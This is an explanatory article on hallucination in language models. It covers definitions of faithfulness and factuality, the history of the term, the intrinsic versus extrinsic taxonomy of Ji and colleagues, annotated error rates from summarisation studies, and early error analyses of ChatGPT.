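# Hallucination in large language models: definitions, taxonomies and early error analyses

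## What does "hallucination" mean when said of a language model?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is fluent text from a language model that is false, or that the model's input does not support. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they also translate and summarise. Typical hallucinations are an invented precedent in a legal filing and a detail in a news summary that appears nowhere in the article. Researchers have never agreed on one definition. Some count only text that departs from a document the user supplied, some count any false statement about the world, and a few count every error a model makes. Much of the disagreement arose because different groups first encountered the problem in different tasks.

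### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) After "The capital of Connecticut is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Hartford" and a little on other words. The software around the model then picks a word, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer of $n$ words is therefore a product of $n$ single steps:

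$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, the text the model starts from, and $w_t$ is the word at position $t$.

The probabilities come from training. Engineers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its computations, so that the words that come next in the text get a higher probability. Chatbots go through further training on example conversations and on people's ratings of answers, but they still write one word at a time. Nothing in the basic procedure compares a finished sentence with the facts. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) wrote in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that training news summarisers word by word on likelihood "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful", so a summary can be inconsistent with its article and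 still have a reasonable probability.

Training also stores much information in the weights. A model that completes the Connecticut sentence correctly relies on a link between state and city held somewhere in the weights, since it has no list of capitals to consult. Researchers call such information parametric knowledge, because the weights are also called parameters. It is all the model can use to answer a closed-book question, which comes with no document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model answers "Haruki Murakami" and adds that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. The remark about the novels is right, but the prize went to Jon Fosse, and the prompt did not include a record of the winner.

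Other tasks come with a source, the text or data the model is supposed to work from. In summarisation the source is the article, in translation it is the sentence in the original language, and in image captioning it is the picture. In data-to-text generation it might be the statistics of a basketball game, which the model turns into a match report. For dialogue, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts the earlier conversation as the source, along with any background sentences given to the system. When a chatbot searches the web before it answers, a closed-book question becomes a task with a source. The model still has its parametric knowledge, which can conflict with the text it retrieves.

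### Faithfulness and factuality

When a model is given a source text, its output can be judged on faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, and on factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and the user asks where Holmes lives. The answer "221B Baker Street" is faithful to the prompt but false as a statement about the real world. The answer that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address is true, but it is unfaithful because it contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues expect a summarisation researcher to call the second answer a hallucination and a researcher in open-domain question answering to disagree.

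The same split between factuality and faithfulness appears in less contrived cases, such as ordinary news summaries. One of the models that Maynez and colleagues tested summarised a BBC article about the London mayoral election and added the year, 2016. The year is correct but does not appear in the article, so it is factual but unfaithful. The BBC journalist's own one-sentence summary also includes the year, which makes it hard to call the addition a mistake. The model's sentence did contain a separate error, as it named a nonexistent Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus in their field on whether a summary may contain true additions of this kind, but they favoured allowing them.

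Factuality and faithfulness are not always this distinct. Ji and colleagues follow Maynez and colleagues in measuring factuality against the world, but they note that other work treats the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms equivalent. In question answering, Ji and colleagues describe the source as "world knowledge", so a faithful answer is a true one. They define hallucination in general as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". A fluent but false answer to a closed-book question fits that definition only if facts about the world count as something the user provided.

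### How the word came to mean an error

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" to describe a desirable result. In the Caltech doctoral thesis *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) tried to build a small neural network that removes noise from fingerprint images. In the first stage, which he called hallucination, the network would produce clean, fingerprint-like stripes from random input. He then planned to modify it so that a noisy real print would lead to a similar clean one.

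*Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) used the word for sharpening the tiny faces in surveillance footage. For each pixel of the enlarged picture, the algorithm found the training face that looked most like the input at that point and borrowed its fine detail. It could combine a few images of 12 by 16 pixels into one of 96 by 128, and the extra pixels were "in effect, hallucinated". Ji and colleagues credit this paper with the first use of the term in computer vision, but Mjolsness's thesis is fourteen years older. The algorithm produced sharp eyebrows and lips from very little evidence in the input, much as a chatbot can supply specific details with little basis. On a set of other pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than ordinary interpolation. Neither was considered a fault, because the aim was plausible facial detail.

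By 2018 researchers also used the word for a fault. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied models that describe photographs. One model captioned a picture of a woman on a cell phone as showing her on a bench, though there was no bench in the picture. They proposed a measure that checks captions for 80 kinds of object and gives either the share of mentioned objects that are missing from the image or the share of captions that mention at least one missing object. On a standard test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned a missing object, depending on the model. The usual scoring methods were a poor guide to these errors. Two of the three shown for the bench caption rated it above another model's caption that didn't mention a bench.

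They also looked for a cause, using a method that needed no access to the captioning models' internals. They trained a separate language model on captions alone and checked whether it would have predicted the same wrong words as the captioning models. For one photograph, a captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", where "fork" was the error. "Fork" was the text-only model's top prediction for the last word, but it was not among the predictions of a model given only the image. Captioning models that hallucinated more also tended to make more errors of this sort, which suggests that they relied too heavily on which words usually go together.

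Translation researchers used the word for a more drastic failure. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations that are "completely untethered from the source material", which excludes a single mistranslated word. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) still uses the word for content detached from the source, including output that gets stuck repeating a phrase, and warns that this differs from hallucination in summarisation or question answering. It also separates hallucinations triggered by a small change to the input, such as a misspelling, from rarer ones that occur without such a change.

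The bar for calling an output a hallucination is much lower in summarisation than in translation. Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the document does not support. By that rule, their annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries they examined. Rates from different tasks are not comparable, because the tasks define hallucination differently. Maynez and colleagues also still use the word in its older, neutral sense when they say that open-ended writing, such as a story, "requires the model to hallucinate text".

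"Hallucination" comes from the Latin *hallucinari*, to wander in the mind (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, 2025). When Ji and colleagues surveyed all these tasks together in 2022, they explained the choice of word through psychology. They borrowed the definition in Jan Dirk Blom's *A Dictionary of Hallucinations*, which describes a hallucination as a percept that a waking person experiences "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus from the extracorporeal world", or more simply, an unreal perception that feels real. They saw a likeness in text that reads as fluent and natural and seems to rest on some real context, when no such context can be found. The analogy is loose, because a hallucination in Blom's sense may deceive the person who has it, while a language model's text may deceive the reader. The comparison also doesn't require the model to perceive anything. Partly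 for such reasons, some researchers prefer the term "confabulation".

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began asking it questions without attaching a document. Its answers then had no source to be unfaithful to, and "hallucination" increasingly meant any false statement. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) defines it as content that "deviates from the real facts, resulting in unfaithful outputs". The paper cites Maynez and colleagues for this definition, although they had measured hallucination against the input document and distinguished "unfaithful" from "not factual". One of its examples is a lawyer who used ChatGPT to help prepare a filing against an airline and got a precedent that did not exist. According to Liu and colleagues, many current papers use the word for fluent content that is factually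 wrong, often without specifying which body of facts they mean.

### Judging a model from its output

Most of this research uses behavioural analysis, which studies a model only through its inputs and outputs. Researchers give the model inputs, collect what it writes, and compare the results with a source or with known facts. This requires no access to the weights, so outsiders can study commercial chatbots whose developers keep the weights private. The alternative is to examine the model's internal states, the vectors of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing each word.

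Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, take that second route. They describe earlier work as "extrinsic, behavioral analysis, primarily examining how users perceive such errors", citing Ji and colleagues, Rawte and colleagues, Bang and colleagues (2023), and a survey by Huang and colleagues. "Extrinsic" here means "from the outside" and is unrelated to the extrinsic hallucinations in Ji and colleagues' scheme. Orgad and colleagues call the older view "human-centric" because it sorts errors by how people interpret them, and they object that such categories need not match the way a model encodes an error. Their own definition covers any error a model makes, including biases and failures of common-sense reasoning.

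"Behavioural" is a mostly fair description of the method, but it is slightly too narrow for Ji and colleagues, who also discuss causes in the training data and report one finding from inside translation models. In these models, attention, the mechanism that weights different parts of the input, tended to concentrate on a single point when the output was hallucinatory, whereas it covered the whole sentence when the translation was correct.

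The phrase about users is harder to defend. What the three central studies did was this:

- Ji and colleagues reviewed the existing literature, task by task.
- Bang and colleagues ran ChatGPT through benchmark tests.
- Rawte and colleagues had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label 75,000 passages from 15 models.

None of these studies set out to measure what people notice, believe or overlook when they use a chatbot. Those with crowd workers come closest, but labelling text for errors differs from using it. Rawte and colleagues collected four annotations for every sentence and combined them with a statistical tool. Maynez and colleagues put their annotators through two pilot studies and told them to mark hallucinations regardless of the summary's quality. Nobody had told the lawyer with the invented precedent that there was an error to find. This research is "user-facing" only in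 the sense that the researchers judged errors from the output, which is also the part of the system a user sees.

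## How did Ji et al. divide hallucinations into two kinds?

Ji and colleagues posted their survey in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it in *ACM Computing Surveys* in March 2023. Most of the systems they covered did a single job from a given source, such as summarising news or writing up sports statistics. They divided hallucinations by how the output relates to that source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic hallucination is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so nobody can check it from the source alone.

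Ji and colleagues illustrate the types with a short news text about vaccines. According to the text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although clinical trials have started. One summary states that the FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019, which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another states that China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine, which is extrinsic because the text mentions trials but not China.

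In the intrinsic example, the summary contradicts the later sentence, which implies that no COVID-19 vaccine is ready yet. Ji and colleagues present it as contradicting the sentence about Ebola, but the FDA could in principle have approved two vaccines in 2019. Compared with the Ebola sentence, the summary names the wrong disease for an approval that really happened. Elsewhere in the survey, they use a clearer case, a summary in which the FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine.

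### Where the division came from

The names "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from the 2020 study of news summaries by Maynez and colleagues, who defined them differently from Ji et al., by where the hallucinated material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms or concepts from the article, while an extrinsic one adds material that the article doesn't contain. One model called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor. Another changed the politician Zac Goldsmith's name to "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because "Nigel" doesn't appear in the article.

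The two definitions often classify a hallucination the same way, but these same summaries show how they can differ. The article gives Goldsmith's first name as Zac, so "Nigel" contradicts it and would be intrinsic by Ji and colleagues' definition. The reverse happens with a third model, which called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues label this intrinsic and explain that the article does not confirm it, but a claim that the article neither confirms nor denies is extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' definition.

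The changed definition had already appeared in an earlier survey, *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), which describes intrinsic errors as facts "contradicted" to the source and extrinsic errors as facts "neutral" to it. The survey credits the terms to Maynez and colleagues but does not mention that its definitions differ from theirs. Other researchers kept the original sense. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), for example, defines intrinsic errors as misinterpretations of the article and extrinsic errors as new information. Rates of "intrinsic hallucination" from two papers can therefore measure different things.

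### How common is each type?

Maynez and colleagues worked with XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary that the journalist wrote as an introduction. They drew 500 articles at random from the test set and collected summaries from four models. PTGen is a recurrent network that can copy words from the article, and TConvS2S is a convolutional network. TranS2S and BERTS2S are Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. TranS2S started from random weights, whereas BERTS2S started from weights already trained on a large amount of general text. The researchers left out a fifth model, a version of GPT that had produced the nonexistent "Zac Goldwin", because it scored badly on automatic metrics.

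The journalists' own sentences brought the total to 2,500 summaries. Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article, marked the unsupported words and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. In the table below, a summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators gave at least one word the same label. Each figure is a percentage of 500 summaries.

| Summaries written by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Extrinsic, but summary true |
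|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 |
| BERTS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not judged |

The journalists have the highest extrinsic rate in the table. Their sentences introduce the articles and often contain facts that the rest of the text doesn't repeat. A model trained on such pairs learns to add details too, but it has no reporting to draw them from. The journalists do much better on intrinsic hallucinations, and this was the only statistically significant difference in that column.

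PTGen's results show why it can help to distinguish the two types. PTGen, which has a copying mechanism, had the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucination, but it still combined copied words into claims that the article doesn't support. The comparison of extrinsic hallucinations also depends on whether one counts summaries or words. PTGen had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic material than BERTS2S, but its hallucinated passages were longer, and annotators marked 12,075 words in its summaries as extrinsic, compared with 9,302 for BERTS2S.

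Maynez and colleagues also used an automatic classifier to label each summary as entailed by the article, contradicted by it or neither. Ji and colleagues' definitions use roughly the same relations. The classifier labelled 20.0% of the journalists' sentences as contradictions, while annotators found intrinsic hallucinations in only 7.4%. For TConvS2S the figures were 33.0% and 17.7%. The classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences rather than whole articles, so some of its contradictions are probably mistakes. Even without those mistakes, the two figures would probably not match, because some contradictions, such as "Nigel Goldsmith", are not intrinsic in Maynez and colleagues' sense.

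Extrinsic errors were also more common than intrinsic ones in other data. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* reported extrinsic errors in 58.8% of the XSum summaries its annotators examined, intrinsic errors in 22.0%, and both in 9.6%.

### How much of the added material is true?

In a second round, Maynez and colleagues asked three annotators to judge whether hallucinated summaries were true, using Wikipedia and Google. They left out the journalists' sentences, which they presumed to be factual. The round covered 1,869 of the 2,000 machine-written summaries. The table's rule, which requires a mark from all three annotators, would have given fewer, so a mark from fewer annotators must have been enough to include a summary. They concluded that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. In the table, the share of summaries with extrinsic material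 that were still true ranges from about 3% for PTGen to just over 10% for BERTS2S, and is about 6% across the four models.

The annotators judged each summary as a whole, so the 6% is the share of summaries in which everything was true. The GPT summary that correctly added "2016" would still have failed because of "Zac Goldwin". The 6% is therefore a poor measure of how many individual additions were true.

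Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, studied 800 summaries of XSum articles generated by BART, another pretrained model. They extracted 2,838 entities, such as names, dates and numbers. Two of the researchers and three graduate students checked each entity against the article and then, if necessary, against the web. The article supported 67.7% of the entities. Another 15.5% were absent from the article but true, and 14.8% were absent and either false or impossible to confirm. Only 1.9% were intrinsic, in Maynez and colleagues' sense.

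About half of the entities that BART added were true. In one case, where the article had only "Mr Juncker", BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", as an editor might have done. The share of true entities may be a little higher than half, because the researchers counted an entity as non-factual if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it.

This doesn't refute the earlier result, because BART is a different model from any in the table, and checking entities misses errors in what a sentence claims about them. A summary can get every name right and still say the wrong person won the election. *CLIFF* (2021) had annotators mark passages of any kind and separate true background knowledge from extrinsic errors. They found at least one extrinsic error in 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of those by another model, PEGASUS. True and false additions are therefore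 both common, often from the same model.

Cao and colleagues also tried to separate true additions from false ones automatically. For each entity $e$ they computed two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e)=P(e\mid c),\qquad p_{\text{pos}}(e)=P(e\mid c,S)$$

Here $c$ is the rest of the summary and $S$ is the article. The first number is the probability a language model assigns to the entity without seeing the article, and the second is the probability a model assigns to it with the article in view. They reasoned that the article should provide little extra evidence for an erroneous entity, so its probability should barely change. Their classifier compared each new entity with the 20 most similar labelled ones, using both probabilities and whether the entity appears in the article.

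The classifier correctly decided whether an entity was hallucinated 93.1% of the time, compared with 92.9% for searching for the entity in the article. Cao and colleagues had removed the intrinsic cases, on which a word search would do badly. The probabilities made a real difference only in deciding whether an entity was factual, where accuracy rose from 81.3% with the word search to 91.0%. Cao and colleagues then used the classifier to penalise only the non-factual entities while training a summariser, and its summaries became more factual without copying more from the articles.

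### What counts as the source in each task

Ji and colleagues wanted one vocabulary for several fields that had been studying hallucination separately. The two types apply to most of these fields, but what counts as the source and how much unsupported content is tolerated vary by task.

Tolerance for hallucination is lowest in summarisation and data-to-text generation, where the task is to report what the source contains. In one example, a basketball table lists 18 wins and 5 losses for the Houston Rockets. A match report that gives their record as 18-4 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The report's claim that Houston has won six of its last seven games may well be true, but it is extrinsic because the table has no information about recent form.

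Ji and colleagues are more lenient with dialogue systems. They accept some unsupported content in open-ended chat, as long as it involves no serious factual errors, because a chatbot that only repeated the earlier conversation and its background sentences would be dull. A chatbot talking about tennis may add that Novak Djokovic has been among the top ten players, even if its background text doesn't mention his ranking. This is an acceptable extrinsic hallucination. Such additions are less acceptable in a hotel-booking system. If its data list a hotel as moderately priced, describing the price as high is an intrinsic hallucination, and adding that the hotel is in San Diego is an extrinsic one. A chatbot that gives two different names for itself can also count as hallucinating intrinsically, because the conversation includes its own earlier turns.

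Ji and colleagues are inconsistent about translation. In their general comparison of tasks, they write that the two types are "not applicable" to it, but in the part on translation they follow earlier work and apply them. Given a Chinese sentence that means "Mike goes to the bookstore on Thursday", the translation "Jerry doesn't go to the bookstore" is intrinsic, while one in which Mike goes "happily" and "with his friend" is extrinsic. The survey also lists a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls, which a system translated as a speech beginning "Blood alone moves the wheel of history". Ji and colleagues put this in a separate category, "detached", which distinguishes it from translations that only add details such as "happily".

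In an example from image captioning, the picture shows a chest of drawers. A caption that puts a mirror on top of it is an intrinsic hallucination, because the top is visible and there is no mirror. A caption that puts letters inside the drawers is extrinsic, because the picture doesn't show what is inside. Absence from the source thus counts as contradiction when the source would have shown the thing if it were there, which the text examples leave implicit. A photograph often meets that condition for objects in plain view, but a news article seldom does, because reporters leave out most of what is true. By Maynez and colleagues' test, the mirror would be extrinsic because it is not in the picture.

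### Where the scheme strains

When a task has one clear source, a checker can identify an intrinsic hallucination by reading that source, but needs outside information to find out whether an extrinsic one is true. Ji and colleagues give this need for outside information as one reason researchers had done little work on extrinsic hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic hallucinations came from a poor grasp of the document and extrinsic ones from a model that wrote too freely. Most automatic measures did not use the distinction, because they could not reliably tell the two types apart.

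Ji and colleagues count extrinsic additions as hallucinations even when they are true, though they acknowledge that such additions can make a text more informative. Most of the researchers they surveyed treated extrinsic content with caution, because a reader can't verify it from the source. An extrinsic hallucination in this sense needs checking but isn't necessarily an error, so anyone who reads a hallucination rate as an error rate will overestimate the number of falsehoods. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) deals with this by dividing extrinsic errors into three groups: content that a web search confirms, content that was once accurate but is now outdated, and content that a search can't confirm.

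Intrinsic hallucinations can also be true, at least under Maynez and colleagues' original definition. They describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States without connecting the two. If a journalist writes "President Obama", the phrase is correct, but Maynez and colleagues call it intrinsic because it combines material from the article in a way the article doesn't support. It could not be intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't contradict anything in the article.

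Carlini and colleagues had shown that people can prompt language models to reproduce email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses from the training data. Ji and colleagues classify this as a form of hallucination because the output isn't faithful to the source content. But the harm comes from the output being accurate, since an invented phone number would do less damage to the owner's privacy. It is also unclear what the source is when the prompt is only a few words for the model to continue. Memorised private data seem better described as a leak, and including them means that the definition of hallucination covers accurate output as well as errors.

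Question answering is the most difficult case. Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for this task, and suggested that existing work mainly dealt with intrinsic hallucination, with world knowledge as the source. On that reading, a plain factual error is intrinsic. For example, the answer naming Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate contradicts the record of the prize.

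The examples in Ji et al. use Wikipedia pages as the source, which is narrower than world knowledge. One system described the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of "30 major U.S. stock indexes", whereas Wikipedia says it covers 30 prominent companies. Ji et al. label this error intrinsic. Another system, asked for the definition of "sadduction", answered that a Sadducee is a person who acts deceitfully, then mentioned the ancient Jewish sect of that name. They label the first claim extrinsic because it can't be verified from the source documents. If the source were world knowledge, a false definition would contradict it and have to be intrinsic.

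In January 2024 Ji and colleagues updated a part of their survey that covers large language models, the general-purpose systems that had become popular with ChatGPT. There they also count departures from world knowledge as hallucinations, but describe hallucination in these models as "more oriented toward the extrinsic type". The Murakami answer would therefore more naturally be extrinsic here, although it would be intrinsic in their discussion of question answering.

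Neither choice of source works well for a closed-book question, because each puts almost all errors under one heading. If the source is the text the user supplied, it contains nothing to contradict, so every factual claim in the answer is extrinsic, including the correct answer, Jon Fosse, whom the prompt doesn't mention. If the source is everything known about the world, nearly every false statement is intrinsic, and only claims that nobody can check are extrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the original distinction "presupposes a single explicit input".

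Later researchers have tried to keep the two names but define them against different sources. *HalluLens* (2025), for instance, defines extrinsic hallucination by the model's training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) does the same, but one of its examples still uses the old sense. The example is the summary about China's COVID-19 vaccine trials, which is extrinsic because the article doesn't contain that information.

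## What did the first error analyses of ChatGPT find?

Within three months of ChatGPT's release, researchers were cataloguing its mistakes. They used categories designed for summaries and translations, although the chatbot often answered without a source text. Their figures describe OpenAI's models of early 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and are not a guide to current chatbots. Two studies mainly collected and sorted errors, while a third also changed the prompt and checked whether the errors went away.

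### ChatGPT on 23 datasets

The broadest early study came from a group in Hong Kong that included Ji and several others who wrote the 2022 survey. *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 23 public datasets covering eight common language tasks, including summarisation, translation, sentiment analysis and question answering. The group posted a first version on 8 February 2023 and published the study at a conference in Bali that November.

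ChatGPT beat earlier language models on most tasks when neither was given examples of the task, and on some tasks it beat models trained specifically for them. It was weaker at reasoning, averaging 63.41% accuracy over ten kinds of reasoning problem. The samples were small, often 30 or 50 items from a dataset, at a time when OpenAI offered ChatGPT only through a chat page, without an API.

To test factual accuracy, Bang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess claims about COVID-19. It judged 46 of 50 scientific claims correctly. Of 50 claims about the social side of the pandemic, it declined to judge 20 and got 22 of the other 30 right. These tests measured how well ChatGPT checks other people's claims, which is a different skill from not making false claims. The researchers also asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and found that it sometimes repeated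 the misconception.

They picked out examples of hallucination from ChatGPT's output on the various tasks and labelled them with Ji and colleagues' two types, but they reported no hallucination rate. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared often, in translation and question answering among other tasks, and some of them were true. Intrinsic ones were rare in summarisation and in dialogue based on supplied facts. The analysis gave no counts or figure for annotator agreement, so "often" and "rare" are impressions, though from people who had studied the subject for a long time.

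### Two types without a source

Bang and colleagues kept the earlier definitions almost unchanged, but compared the output with "the source or input". For a closed-book question, the input is only the question, so nearly everything the model asserts is extrinsic, as with the Nobel Prize answers. An answer is intrinsic only if it contradicts the question itself, for instance by naming a third person when the user asked which of two people was older. Bang and Ji later revised the types in *HalluLens*.

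The study's best-known statement about hallucination is in its abstract, where Bang and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT "generates more extrinsic hallucinations from its parametric memory" because it has no access to an external knowledge base. Both the observation and the causal explanation have problems.

It is unclear what "more" is compared with in this observation. It could mean more than intrinsic hallucinations or more than other models produce. In the first case, the definitions largely guarantee the result, since closed-book answers can almost never be intrinsic hallucinations. The second comparison would require hallucination rates for other models, which the study does not include.

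The explanation is an inference, because none of the experiments varied ChatGPT's access to a knowledge base. A test would have asked the same model the same questions with and without a searchable collection of facts, then compared the errors. A model with nothing to consult will plausibly make more things up. But the summarisation models that Maynez and colleagues tested were given the whole article and still added unsupported material to most of their summaries, so having a source text is not enough to prevent extrinsic hallucination.

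Bang and colleagues kept the explanation in the abstract when they revised their preprint on 9 November 2023, but left it out of the abstract of the conference version. They may have had doubts too, or may just have needed the space.

### An archive of failures

*A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) sorts examples of ChatGPT's errors into eleven categories, including reasoning, factual errors, mathematics, coding and bias. Borji did not use a test set. Most of the examples came from Twitter, and the main inspiration for the list was a public collection of ChatGPT errors on GitHub. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of language models, were assembling a similar collection with help from the public.

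One screenshot is enough to show that a failure can happen, and thousands of users will try things that no benchmark designer would think of. But an archive of these examples can't show how often failures happen, because nobody knows how many ordinary answers went unposted. People tend to post a chatbot's answer when it is funny or alarming, so the number of examples in a category depends on what users noticed and thought worth sharing, as well as on what ChatGPT got wrong.

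Borji's categories also mix types of error, such as "factual errors", with types of task, such as "coding". A program that calls a nonexistent function could go under either. This matters little in a list meant to help developers find weak spots, but it makes the categories a poor starting point for explaining the errors.

### Sorting 79 wrong answers

In *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023) complained that earlier work, including Bang's and Borji's, had mostly identified and categorised problems without investigating their causes. They wanted to know whether the model answered wrongly because it lacked a fact, failed to retrieve a fact it had, reasoned badly or misunderstood the question.

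The analysis used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Of these, 80 were easy, 60 medium and 60 hard. GPT-3.5 had to answer them closed-book, without seeing the articles. It got 121 right and 79 wrong.

Zheng and colleagues classified the wrong answers using thematic analysis, a qualitative research method. The analyst starts without fixed categories, notes specific features of each item, and then groups the notes into broader themes. This produced four error types, which they checked against another 40 questions.

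- A comprehension error is a misreading of the question. In one badly worded question, the model had to choose whether the Shiloh Shepherd or the American Hairless Terrier was a rare variant of the Rat Terrier. The question began with "what" instead of "which", and GPT-3.5 took all three breeds as possible ancestors and named a fourth.
- A factualness error comes from missing or incorrect facts. Asked whether the New Orleans Outfall Canals are the same length as the Augusta Canal, the model said no and gave two different lengths. The reference answer is yes.
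- A specificity error is an answer at the wrong level of detail. The model gave the shared profession of Kobo Abe and Agatha Christie as "author", where the dataset has "playwright".
- In an inference error, the model has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion. It stated that Muse has more members than The Raconteurs, then wrote that Muse has three and The Raconteurs four.

In the last example, the model answered "Muse" before it had written down either count. Because it writes one word at a time, this order may have contributed to the error.

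Many of these failures are not hallucinations in the usual sense. "Author" is a true answer that the dataset's answer key rejects. When asked which of two mines was more valuable, the model answered that it could not provide a valuation, but added that one mine was producing gold and the other had been idle for years. Zheng and colleagues counted this as an inference error because the answer included these facts but did not name the working mine. The 79 wrong answers are therefore those that did not give the expected answer, and it is unknown how many contain false statements.

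A later version, which Zheng et al. presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, has the same four error types but quite different counts. The table gives the number of errors out of 200 questions in each version. "With evidence" means the researchers added the Wikipedia sentences needed to answer the question.

| Error type | GPT-3.5, May 2023 | With evidence | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, later version | With evidence | GPT-4 |
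|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 16 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Factualness | 31 | 0 | 28 | 46 | 6 | 37 |
| Specificity | 14 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Inference | 18 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| All errors | 79 | 15 | 59 | 70 | 14 | 51 |

Factual errors made up 39% of GPT-3.5's failures in the paper's May version and 66% in the later one. Comprehension errors fell from 20% to 16%, specificity errors from 18% to 9%, and inference errors from 23% to 10%. Both versions describe the factual share as "nearly half", which fits neither figure well. The later text still ranks inference errors second, although its table puts them third.

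The later version does include a measure of annotator agreement. Two annotators worked separately before comparing notes, and Zheng and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the annotators agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Theirs was 0.84, which is high, but it only shows that two people applied the scheme alike on one occasion. Between the versions, the number of inference errors fell by more than half and the number of correct answers also changed, so the questions, the model's answers or the grading must have differed. Zheng and colleagues don't comment on the change.

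It would be unwise to rely on any of these percentages, but factual errors are the largest group for both models in both versions. GPT-4 reduced them only modestly, from 31 to 28 in one version and from 46 to 37 in the other.

### Was the fact missing, or did the model fail to recall it?

To get closer to the causes of these four types of wrong answer, Zheng and colleagues turned to three abilities that a model needs to answer correctly. They called the facts required for a question its "essential knowledge". Memorisation is having this knowledge stored in the model's weights, recall is being able to retrieve it when given the question, and reasoning is being able to work out the answer from it.

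They tested these abilities by following up on the questions that GPT-3.5 had failed for lack of knowledge or reasoning. First they asked for the essential facts directly, for example the length of each canal. If the model got these wrong, they attributed the original error to memorisation. If it got them right, they repeated the original question in the same conversation. They attributed the error to recall if the model now answered correctly, because it had needed a reminder of something it already knew, and to reasoning if it still answered wrongly.

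By this test, 70.2% of the failures were due to memorisation, 14.9% to recall and 14.9% to reasoning. The same researchers had attributed a larger share to reasoning when they labelled errors by reading the answers. In the May table, 18 of the 49 factual and inference errors, or 37%, are inference errors, which is more than double the share due to reasoning in the follow-up test. Some answers that looked like bad reasoning must therefore have come from a model that couldn't supply the facts when asked.

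The test may overcount missing facts. In the later version, Zheng and colleagues define a fact as memorised if some suitable prompt will make the model produce it. They dropped reasoning from this part of the study and attributed 6 of the 46 factual errors to recall and the other 40 to memorisation. But a wrong answer to one direct question doesn't show that no other prompt would have worked, so 40 is better read as a maximum for missing facts and 6 as a minimum for failures of recall.

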